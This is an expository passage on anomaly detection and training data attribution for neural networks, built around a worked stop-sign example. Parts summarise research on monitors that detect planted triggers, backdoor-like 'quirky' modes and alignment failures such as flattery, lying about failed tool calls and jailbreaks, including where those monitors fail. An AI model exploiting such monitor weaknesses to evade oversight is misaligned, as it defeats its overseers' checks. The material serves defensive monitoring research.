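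*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for unsafe prompts, averages the vectors of all tokens in a prompt at the second-to-last layer and stores one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe ones. It treats a prompt far from both means as unfamiliar. Averaging can hide a single strange token, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a monitor for models that control robots, calculates the Mahalanobis distance at each token position and reports the largest. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the last token of the prompt, but measures how much its vector changes from each layer to the next. Planted triggers produced the strongest signal in the middle layers of Llama-3, somewhat later in Qwen and near the end in Gemma-2, so the method combines the distances from all layers.

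Showing similar training passages is harder than showing similar pictures. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to build each prediction from a few active prototypes. Users can look up these prototypes and the training passages near them. In one example from a collection of simple stories, the likely next words include "help", "glue" and "patience", and the passages near one active prototype involve care, effort and creativity. Such passages give the reader a rough theme more than a specific precedent, and the method requires a model trained this way.

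In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested something close to the question about B. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names, such as Alice, and by a faulty rule when it contained others, such as Bob. The reference set contained easy questions with Alice-like names. The monitor then had to detect the faulty mode on harder questions with new names.

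The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. On questions where both modes give the same answer, just as A and B get the same label, the averages were 0.828 and 0.750. The monitors could therefore often detect that a different process had produced the same answer, though they made many errors.

Behind these averages, results differed greatly between topics. For Llama, the average over all the detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks and between 0.42 and 0.53 on the five other topics, which is no better than guessing. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule on three of those five topics, so there was little to detect, but it had learned the rule on the other two, sentiment and population. Changing the distance measure rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with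 those for the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

The experiment also shows how a monitor can succeed for the wrong reason. When each mode had only one name, detection was mostly easier, probably because the monitor responded to the unfamiliar name and not the faulty reasoning.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a Mahalanobis distance to a safety classifier could help catch harmful behaviour that the classifier was not trained on, such as extreme flattery or lying about a failed tool call. At a setting that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier alone caught an average of 31.3% across seven such types of failure. Adding the distance raised this to 38.1%. The paper reports higher averages,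 38.8% and 44.8%, because it also includes unsafe conversations of a familiar kind, about 91% of which the classifier caught. The gain was large for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), from 46.3% to 64.7%, but the combination still caught only 1.8% of the conversations in which the model wrote insecure code.

The combination also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, because the reference set contained nothing like them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut this to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. Before such examples can be added, someone has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

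The activations in this experiment came from the safety classifier, which reads the finished conversation, not from the model that wrote the answers. A large distance therefore means the conversation is unlike those in the reference set, but it doesn't show whether the answering model reached its answer in an unusual way.

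## Comparing attributions with those of training examples

The same comparison can use attributions in place of activations. The user computes an attribution vector for each reference example, stores the vectors by predicted class, and measures how far the new example's vector lies from those of its predicted class. This takes one backward pass per example in addition to the forward pass needed to compare activations. With attributions, a neuron that fired without affecting the label should no longer cause a prediction to be flagged as unusual.

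### When attributions change the distance

Suppose the reference set for "stop sign" contains a clean sign, a slightly faded one, and the same two signs with a smudge. Their activations for the octagon and sticker neurons are (1, 0), (0.8, 0), (1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2). The mean is (0.9, 0.1), both standard deviations are 0.1, and the two neurons' activations are uncorrelated. B, at (0.2, 1), lies 7 standard deviations below the mean for the octagon neuron and 9 above it for the sticker neuron, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(7² + 9²) = 11.4.

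The attributions are the activations times the output weights, 2 and 1.5. Their means are (1.8, 0.15) and their standard deviations (0.2, 0.15). B's attributions, (0.4, 1.5), are again 7 standard deviations below and 9 above the means, so the distance is again 11.4. A fixed output weight only rescales a coordinate, which doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance.

We can add a third neuron that responds to flames and has an output weight of 0. A new picture shows a sign like A in front of a burning car. The third neuron's activation is 5 standard deviations above its mean. For the sign, the other two neurons' activations are each 1 standard deviation from their means.

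| Input | Activation distance | Attribution distance |
|---|---|---|
| B | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Sign like A in front of a fire | √(1 + 1 + 25) = 5.2 | √(1 + 1) = 1.4 |

The third neuron's attribution is 0 for every picture, so it adds nothing to the second column. The 1.4 is the right number for checking whether the label "stop sign" had its usual basis, because the fire had nothing to do with the label. The 5.2 is for checking whether the network is operating in conditions that occurred in its training. The network's other outputs may also depend on the third neuron, and an attribution for the stop-sign score doesn't cover those outputs.

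The advantage disappears if the third neuron's output weight is 0.01 instead of 0. Its attributions become tiny, but so does their spread, which leaves the neuron 5 standard deviations from the mean and returns the attribution distance to 5.2. Adding a small constant to every variance can restore the advantage. If the third neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1, adding 0.01 to each attribution's variance lowers the distance for the fire picture to 1.3 and leaves B at 9.8. Straight-line distance is another remedy, because it keeps the scale that the weights provide.

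In earlier layers, an attribution is usually not a fixed rescaling of the activation, because the gradient depends on the input. The same activation can therefore contribute a lot to one prediction and nothing to another, and distances between attributions can differ from distances between activations even when no weight is near 0.

### Prototypes built from attributions

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) turned this comparison into a method for image classifiers, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). PCX works on a trained network without changing it. For every training image of a class, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compute the attribution of each neuron in one hidden layer to the class's score. In a convolutional layer, it sums each neuron's attributions over all positions. It then divides each image's attribution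 vector by the sum of its absolute values, so that the entries can be read as shares.

The next step fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class, which describes them as several bell-shaped clouds:

p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ · N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

Here ν is an attribution vector, μᵢ and Cᵢ are the mean and covariance matrix of cloud i, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. Each mean is a prototype, and PCX shows the training image closest to it. For a new prediction, log p(ν) under the predicted class measures how typical its attributions are of that class. The difference from the nearest prototype, Δ = ν − μᵢ, shows which neurons the network used more or less than in the prototype.

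The mixture matters when a class has more than one typical pattern of attributions. Suppose half of the training signs have full stickers, so the attributions form clouds around (1.8, 0.15) and (1.8, 1.5), each with standard deviations of 0.2 for the octagon and 0.15 for the sticker. A single Gaussian would have its mean at (1.8, 0.825), so a good octagon with half a sticker would look like the most typical sign, although it lies 4.5 standard deviations from both groups. With two Gaussians, B is 11.4 standard deviations from the clean signs and 7 from the stickered ones. Its difference from the nearer prototype is (−1.4, 0), so the octagon contributed too little and the sticker contributed the usual amount.

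Dividing the attributions by their sum makes the differences easier to read. For the four reference signs at the start of this section, the average shares are 93% for the octagon neuron and 7% for the sticker neuron. B's shares are 21% and 79%, so the network relied on the octagon 72 percentage points less than it did for the reference signs, and on the sticker 72 points more. Dividing by the sum also makes a badly faded sign look exactly like A, as dividing activations by their length does.

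Dreyer and colleagues give an example much like B. A network correctly labelled a picture of an ostrich, but the likelihood was low compared with other ostriches. The difference vector showed that a fence in the picture contributed much more to the prediction than in the nearest prototype, while neurons for the shape of the head contributed less. A list of the most active or most important neurons would have included the fence but could not have shown that a fence is unusual for this class.

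A prediction can have a high likelihood and still rely on a spurious feature if that feature is common in the reference set, as stickers would be in a set with a thousand stickered signs. In the ImageNet class "carton", the prototype's most characteristic neuron responds to a Chinese watermark printed over the pictures, so a new watermarked picture would look ordinary. Other training images of cartons contained cats, and the network used cat features as evidence for "carton".

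The same thing happened with an image that PCX should have flagged. VGG-16 labelled a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted it as familiar. Many training images of Windsor ties have a low resolution, so one prototype has a high attribution for a neuron that responds to blur, and the new picture matched that prototype. PCX failed to detect the outlier, but comparing the picture with the prototype showed why, which a deviation score alone could not have done.

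A different approach is to make the examples part of the prediction. Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, train a second network to imitate the original. The second network calculates its class scores from the input's similarity to a fixed set of real training images, and relevance propagation marks the pixels that the input and each of these images have in common. The sum of the similarities is the outlier score. The explanation is accurate for the second network, but it describes the original only as far as the second network imitates it.

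### Sorting the training examples by their grounds

The model may rely on spurious features to classify some of the prototypes, so it is worth inspecting the reference set before using it for comparison. Checking the saliency maps one at a time is slow.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated the search with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. SpRAy computes a saliency map for every image of a class with LRP, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. This treats each map as a point in a network of links, where the strength of the link between maps hᵢ and hⱼ can be:

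sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how close two maps must be to count as similar. The clustering computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where S is the matrix of similarity strengths between all pairs of maps and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. If the maps form separate groups, L has one eigenvalue near 0 for each group, and the next eigenvalue is much larger.

You can check this by hand with four signs, two clean and two with stickers. Suppose the strength is 1 between maps of the same kind (including a map and itself) and 0.1 between maps of different kinds. Every row then sums to 2.2, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

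Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older kind of image classifier, which does not use a neural network, and found four groups among its pictures of horses. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on a source tag in the corner in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The researchers confirmed the finding by removing the tag, after which the classifier no longer recognised the horses, and by pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the label from "car" to "horse".

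SpRAy also revealed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which in aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the network's maps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

For checking a new prediction, SpRAy is mainly useful for deciding which precedents to trust. A person can label each group as acceptable or not, and a prediction that falls into a source-tag group then has precedents that shouldn't be trusted. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so different groups can reflect the same strategy. The two source-tag groups, for example, both reflect reliance on the tag, which appears in two places.

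Later work addresses this and other limits. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger datasets and ranks classes for inspection by the size of the jump between eigenvalues. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) clusters brain scans as well as their attribution maps. If the scans alone form the same groups, the groups may reflect the data more than the classifier.

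Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend attributions from a deeper layer when two features overlap in the image, as redness and outline do in a stop sign. Several methods for correcting a network's reliance on a misleading feature require labels showing which training images contain that feature. To test SpRAy, Delzer and Bender ran each method once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They concluded that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when one group is very small.

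The small-group problem comes partly from the method. Suppose only two of a thousand signs have stickers, and SpRAy links each map to its ten nearest neighbours. Each stickered sign is then linked to at least nine clean ones, and clustering may never separate the pair. Clustering is therefore worst at finding model behaviours with few precedents, which are the ones that matter most when a new prediction looks odd.

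### Attributions against activations on images

The main claim for attributions is that they separate ordinary from unusual predictions better than activations do. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on families of similar ImageNet animals, such as cats or terriers. They modelled eight classes from a family with eight prototypes, then measured how well the likelihood under this model separated images of those classes from images of five other classes in the same family. They averaged the scores over many layers of each network, where 50 is chance level and 100 is perfect separation.

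| What the prototypes contain | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP attributions | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| LRP attributions, straight-line distance | 69.0 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| Gradient times input | 70.4 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Average activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Maximum activation | 54.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

The second row uses a simpler clustering method and no covariance matrices but still performs much better than both activation rows, so most of the gain comes from the attributions and not from the shape of the clusters. Adding prototypes improved detection but made the prototypes vary more between subsets of the training data. Attribution prototypes were also somewhat less stable than activation prototypes. On VGG-16, for example, the similarity between prototypes from different subsets was 91.7 for attributions and 99.3 for maximum activations.

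The test probably exaggerates the advantage for checking a single prediction, for two reasons. First, it averages over layers, including early ones where activations contain little about the class, while a practical monitor would use a late layer. Second, an attribution depends on which class's score it explains. Suppose a stop sign and a speed-limit sign both had the activations (1, 1). If each sign's attributions explained its own class's score, they would be (2, 1.5) for the stop sign and (0, 1.5) for the speed-limit sign, because the speed-limit score from earlier uses only the sticker neuron. The outliers in the test came from classes that the networks had learned, so if each image's attributions explained its predicted class, they would have partly revealed the label. A comparison within the predicted class can't benefit from this.

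A second test used images from unrelated collections, such as textures and photographs of rooms. Dreyer and colleagues used one Gaussian per class and the last convolutional layer. The figures are AUROC percentages, averaged over three networks and four collections.

| Networks trained on | PCX | Energy | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 98.0 | 87.4 | 92.0 | 80.8 |
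| CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 99.1 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 84.3 |

Energy, which combines the scores of all classes into one number and needs no stored examples, did slightly better than PCX on two of the three. PCX beat the Mahalanobis distance on all three, but the Mahalanobis distance sometimes gave very strange results. For VGG-16 trained on birds, it scored 16.9 on one collection, far worse than guessing. For EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, where it worked properly, it and PCX scored within one point of each other on every collection.

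The covariance matrices also can't have contributed much to the good result on birds. That dataset has about 30 training images per class, far too few to estimate a reliable matrix over the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The straight-line version of PCX scored 97.1 on birds, almost as high as the full version.

#### Endoscopy images

In *NERO*, Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025) used neuron attributions to flag unfamiliar findings in images of the digestive tract. They trained classifiers on normal anatomy only and treated images of disease as unfamiliar. Their deviation score starts with the distance from a new image's attributions in the last layer before the output to the nearest class average.

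| Network and dataset | Attribution-based score | Mahalanobis distance on activations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Kvasir | 90.76 | 84.05 |
| DeiT, Kvasir | 92.73 | 94.50 |
| ResNet-18, GastroVision | 75.95 | 65.93 |
| DeiT, GastroVision | 82.03 | 75.68 |

These are AUROC percentages. The attribution-based score did better in three of the four settings, though another method beat both scores in the two ResNet-18 settings. The comparison does not isolate the effect of attributions, because the attribution-based score also adds the attribution of the bias (the constant in each class's score) and multiplies the result by the size of the activations of the *least* relevant neurons. As with the fire behind the stop sign, neurons that don't affect the label can still carry information about whether the input is unfamiliar.

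Chhetri and colleagues' attributions may just be rescaled activations, depending on which network output their formula uses. The formula multiplies a neuron's share of the input to each class's score by the network's output for that class, then adds up the results. If the output is the score itself, the total input cancels, leaving the activation times a fixed number. The bias attribution would then be the same for every image. Since they found the bias attribution useful for detection, they presumably used another output, such as probabilities.

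#### Detection without stored attributions

*GAIA* (2023) shows that attributions can also help detect unfamiliar images without a reference set. It builds on the observation that saliency maps for such images tend to look messy. One of its two measures is the share of nonzero gradients in each neuron's map, which tends to be higher for unfamiliar images. The other uses the average gradient of each map. The deviation score combines the values for all neurons in the chosen layers.

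On CIFAR-10 with ResNet34, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the first measure wrongly accepted 3.26% of unfamiliar images, compared with 26.36% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet the second measure did better than the first, but it wrongly accepted 37.42%, compared with 32.18% for a method that edits activations. Later layers worked best. Performance was poor on transformers, for which the usual saliency methods are less suitable.

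These results are strong for detecting unfamiliar images, but they aren't evidence about whether a prediction has precedents. When applied to the small network's inputs, the first measure gives B the same value as a clean sign with a faint smudge, because all three gradients are nonzero for both. It also gives different values to the two nearly identical photographs in the section on stability, because only one activates the octagon neuron.

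### Attributions against activations in language models

The language-model experiments gave a less favourable result. Johnston and colleagues used models that answered correctly for some names in the prompt and by a faulty rule for others. They ran the same detectors on attributions as on activations. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens), they used attribution patching to estimate how the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. This gave one vector of effects per layer.

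The table shows the average AUROC over ten tasks. For Mistral 7B, the activation averages leave out the squaring task, which the attribution averages include. The last column gives the attribution averages without it.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, same nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 0.639 | 0.827 | 0.814 |
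| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.730 | 0.850 | 0.837 |

On Mistral, attributions do as well as activations or slightly worse when both are compared on the same tasks, although attributions seem slightly better in the published averages. On Llama, attributions are clearly worse with the Mahalanobis distance. Nearly all of that gap comes from the five arithmetic tasks, where activations averaged 0.99 and attributions 0.82. Leaving out the three topics on which Llama had not learned the faulty rule widens the overall gap, to 0.86 for activations and 0.70 for attributions.

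On the questions where both modes give the same answer, the Mahalanobis distance on attributions scored 0.682 for Llama and 0.831 for Mistral, compared with 0.750 and 0.828 on activations. Attributions scored lower on the other questions, at 0.609 for Llama and 0.811 for Mistral, although Johnston and colleagues had reason to expect them to help most there, since changing the right head should turn a faulty answer into the correct one.

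On some tasks, one kind of evidence worked and the other didn't, which the averages don't show. When Mistral's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attributions and 0.513 on activations. When the task was to classify the sentiment of a text, it scored 0.432 on attributions and 0.658 on activations. Across tasks and layers, the results for an attribution detector and an activation detector had a correlation of 0.60, much lower than the correlation between two activation detectors. In several cases, activations did no better than chance and attributions did modestly better, while the reverse happened in few cases.

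Joining the activations and attributions into one vector did not improve detection, although two partly independent signals should be more useful together. A likely reason is that the activations far outnumber the attributions. Each layer of these models has 32 attention heads, with one attribution each, and a running state of 4,096 activations. The Mahalanobis distance puts all coordinates on the same scale, so the 32 attributions can hardly change it. Calculating two separate distances and raising an alarm if either is large would avoid this, but would cause more false alarms.

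The size difference also limits what the experiment shows about attributions in general. Dreyer and colleagues compared activations and attributions of the same neurons, whereas here the attributions describe how much each head mattered and the activations describe everything the model has computed so far, including details of the question. A head can also have the same effect under the correct and the faulty rule if it does a similar job in both. Attributions to individual neurons might work better, but they would need many more reference examples.

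One variant used the estimated effect of each change on the accuracy of a probe instead of its effect on the final answer. The probe was a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answers on trusted questions from its activations. With the Mahalanobis distance, this variant scored 0.833 on the nine shared tasks on Mistral, slightly above the 0.816 for activations. On Llama it scored 0.652, still well below activations. Neither kind of evidence was consistently better, and the choice of model and task mattered more than the choice between them.

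All of these tasks have a yes-or-no answer. In free text, attributions for different tokens explain different scores, so few reference examples would be comparable with a new prediction. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) offers one way to compare them. It builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and reduces the graph to a fixed number of structural properties, so graphs of different sizes for different outputs become vectors of the same length. A classifier uses these vectors to predict whether the step is correct. It can show whether a step's graph resembles known errors, but it needs examples of both correct and incorrect steps, while a deviation score needs only examples of normal behaviour.

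Keenan and colleagues measure influence instead of comparing vectors. They report an AUROC of at least 0.98 for several kinds of planted behaviour in language models, even when attackers had disguised the activations.

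## Finding the training examples that shaped the prediction

Comparing activations or attributions shows which training pictures B resembles. Finding the pictures that led the network to treat stickers as evidence requires measuring influence, which is how much B's score would change if the network had been trained without a particular example, or with more or less weight on it.

### Leaving one picture out

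We can compute influence exactly when the training set is very small. Suppose we fix the neurons h1 and h2 and train only their outgoing weights, w₁ and w₂. The training set has eight pictures, each with a target score. Four are clean signs like A, with targets of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The other four are like D = (1, 1, 1), a perfect stop sign with a full sticker, and have targets of 3, 3, 3 and 5. The loss for a picture is half the squared difference between its score and its target.

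Clean signs score w₁ and stickered signs score w₁ + w₂. The total loss is lowest when each kind of sign scores the average of its targets, which is 2 for clean signs and 3.5 for stickered ones. So w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1.5, as in the original network, and B scores 1.9.

If we leave out the stickered sign with a target of 5, the average target for stickered signs falls to 3, w₂ falls to 1 and B scores 1.4. That picture's influence on B's score is 1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5. If we instead leave out the clean sign with a target of 3, w₁ falls to 1.67, w₂ rises to 1.83 and B scores 2.17, which gives that picture an influence of −0.27.

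In the second result, the clean sign lowered B's score even though it had a high target. The sign raised the weight of the octagon neuron, but stickered signs contain octagons too, so the sticker's weight had to fall by the same amount to keep their average at 3.5. B's score fell because B depends mostly on its sticker.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017) adapted influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to estimate such effects in neural networks without retraining. For a training example z and an output φ, the estimate is:

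influence of z on φ ≈ −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The last term, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights. Here it is the picture's loss factor (its score minus its target) times its activations. For the stickered sign with a target of 5, this is −1.5 · (1, 1).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights change. Multiplying an example's gradient by the inverse of H gives the shift in weights that the example caused. The shift is small in directions where the other examples strongly constrain the weights.

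The remaining term, ∇φ, converts that shift into a change in the output. For B's score, ∇φ is B's activations, (0.2, 1). The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against the gradient.

For the eight pictures, H has the rows (8, 4) and (4, 4), and its inverse has the rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.5). Multiplying the inverse by B's activations gives (−0.2, 0.45). The dot product of this vector with a clean sign's activations, (1, 0), is −0.2, and with a stickered sign's, (1, 1), is 0.25. Applying the loss factors and the minus sign gives an estimated influence of −0.2 for the clean sign and 0.375 for the stickered one.

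Both estimates are three quarters of the exact values. The formula calculates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, then scales it up in proportion to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely. With 1,000 pictures of each kind, the error would be only 0.1%.

An example that the network fits perfectly has a loss factor of 0 and therefore no influence. This is correct for the two clean signs with a target of 2, since leaving one of them out changes neither average. The same property causes problems in language models, as the tests below show.

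### Gradient similarity

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion rows and a billion columns. The simplest way to avoid it is to compare the gradients directly. If we take gradients only over the output weights and ignore the loss factors, the gradient for a picture is its activations. The similarity to B is then 0.2 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 0.2 for A and 0.2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 1.2 for D.

The reason for comparing gradients is that a training step on z, with learning rate η, changes the loss on a new input z′ by about −η ∇ℓ(z′)·∇ℓ(z). If the gradients point the same way, learning from z also lowers the loss on z′. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds up this effect over copies of the weights saved during training:

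TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z; wₜ) · ∇ℓ(z′; wₜ)

The table compares the estimates for the two pictures left out above. The last column is a single gradient product, computed from the final weights and the size of each loss factor.

| Training picture | Exact influence on B's score | Influence function | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign with target 3 | −0.27 | −0.20 | 0.2 |
| Stickered sign with target 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |

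The gradient product has not been multiplied by a learning rate, so only its order and whether it is positive or negative are comparable. It correctly ranks the stickered sign first, but its value for the clean one has the wrong plus or minus sign. A single step on the clean sign would raise w₁, and B's score with it. Later steps on the stickered signs would then lower w₂, but the product does not include this effect.

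A variant called Grad-Cos divides the product by the lengths of both gradients, so that examples with large gradients don't dominate. The similarity to B is then 0.20 for A and 0.83 for D. A picture of a sticker alone, with activations (0, 1), scores 0.98, ahead of D, although its raw product is smaller (1.0 against 1.2). These measures are close to finding nearest neighbours in activation space when the gradients cover only the output weights, and differ from it more when the gradients cover earlier layers too.

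### Sampling the weights instead of inverting the Hessian

The Hessian of a neural network usually has no inverse, because many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. Kreer and colleagues (2026) avoid the inversion by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones, which Keenan and colleagues explain and build on. The Bayesian influence function is:

influence of z on φ = −Cov over sampled w of [ℓ(z; w), φ(w)]

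If the loss on z tends to be low in the samples where the output is high, z supports the output. Samples with a low training loss are more likely, and a second term keeps them near the trained weights w\*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−β L(w)) · N(w; w\*, γ⁻¹I)

Here L is the total training loss, β sets its weight, and γ sets how close the samples stay to w\*. To draw the samples, a program starts at w\* and repeatedly takes a small gradient step, moves slightly back towards w\*, and adds random noise.

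In the eight-picture example, with β = 1 and γ = 0, the sampled weights have a variance of 0.25 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂, and a covariance of −0.25. These are exactly the entries of H⁻¹, so the method again gives −0.2 and 0.375. The covariance is negative because the targets fix the sum of w₁ and w₂ for the stickered signs, so w₂ tends to be low in samples where w₁ is high. In a deep network, the result matches the classical formula only approximately, with βH + γI in place of H. Adding γI makes the matrix invertible if γ is large enough to outweigh any downward curvature.

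### Which part of the training picture mattered

Knowing that D influenced B's score doesn't show whether D's sticker or its octagon was responsible. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) combine training data attribution with feature attribution. They calculate the Grad-Cos similarity between a new image and a training image, then take the gradient of that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels.

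For B and D, ignoring the loss factors, the gradient of the similarity is −0.28 for D's redness, −0.28 for its outline and 0.28 for its sticker. D's sticker makes it similar to B, and a stronger octagonal outline would make it less similar. The map also depends on the new image. One of Bacha and George's examples uses a training photograph of a person and a dog. The map highlights the person when the new image shows a person, and the dog when it shows a dog.

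To test the maps, they kept only the highest-ranked pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour, and trained for one more step on the result. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the new image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The difference was statistically significant for every share of pixels up to 60%. Training on the full image lowered the loss by 0.22, so the highlighted pixels account for only part of the effect.

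The method can also help explain errors. When a classifier labelled a sheep "dog", Bacha and George looked for the training images whose gradients pointed most strongly against the correct label. The two most harmful were an image of a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog.

In another experiment, they added a red square to the corner of every sheep picture in a training set of sheep and cows. The classifier then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM on such a picture highlighted the sheep, because it could not highlight the missing square that caused the error. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their maps highlighted the square. Looking at influential training images is therefore another way to find an encoded absence, provided that the missing feature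 appears in those images.

#### Outliers

Bacha and George chose Grad-Cos partly because influence functions often returned unusual or mislabelled training images that did not look like the new one. Such images have high losses and so tend to rank near the top for many different inputs, but they may still be influential. In the eight-picture example, the stickered sign with a target of 5 is an outlier and has the largest influence on B. An outlier can shape a prediction and still be useless as a precedent for it. Choosing a method because its examples look sensible therefore favours plausibility over faithfulness, as it does with heat maps.

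### Early doubts about influence functions

In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that influence estimates were often reasonable for shallow networks but poor for deeper ones. A year later, Bae, Ng and colleagues explained part of the error. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but people usually stop training a neural network well before that. Adding γI to the Hessian, as above, makes the formula usable, but the result is then closer to the effect of continuing to train from the current weights, without moving far from them, than to the effect of retraining from scratch.

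Leaving one example out is also a noisy standard because random differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single example, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out. Researchers in 2026 avoided these problems by controlling either the randomness or the training data.

### Replaying a training run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, controlled the randomness. They left an example out of a single training step, repeated all the later steps with the same batches of data, and recorded how much the loss on a held-out example changed. They compared this change with estimates that follow the same run:

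estimate = η ∇ℓ(z′; w_T)ᵀ [Π (I − ηₜHₜ)] ∇ℓ(z; w)

The product runs over all the steps after the one that used z, and w_T is the final weights. Each factor accounts for how a later step changes the effect of z. The gradient product lacks these factors, which it would need to have a clean sign.

Earlier versions of this estimate assumed plain gradient descent, but most current models are trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimates and the measured changes for GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text and Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on instructions.

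| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser roughly doubled the correlation, but it was still poor on Llama at the higher learning rate. Each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. Estimates are therefore best for examples the model saw near the end of training. Pretraining a large model takes far more steps than these experiments did, so estimates for text the model saw early in pretraining are probably worse.

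### Planting and removing facts

The other approach is to control what the training data contain. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts. One task taught functions that always return the same value, and another taught made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. Because the facts were invented, the model could have learned them only from the researchers' documents. The researchers measured each method's recall, the share of a fact's documents that it ranked at the top.

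With one document per fact, TRAK, which compares compressed gradients after correcting for curvature, had a recall of about 0.9 on the functions. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, its recall fell below 0.1. The same change lowered the recall of EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, from 0.70 to 0.45. Some decline is expected, since each document matters less when 49 others state the same fact. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's recall to almost 0, even with one document per fact. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

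Yu and colleagues traced much of this to two choices. One is averaging over a whole document, when only a few of its tokens state the fact. The other is the loss factor. If the model gives a token the probability p, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) · gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the usual loss gives a gradient only 1% as large. The model has learned the important token well, so the token hardly counts, just as the perfectly fitted clean signs had no influence.

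In one setting with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents added, a plain gradient product had a recall of 0.01. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall to 0.30, switching to log-odds instead raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all settings, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods they apply to.

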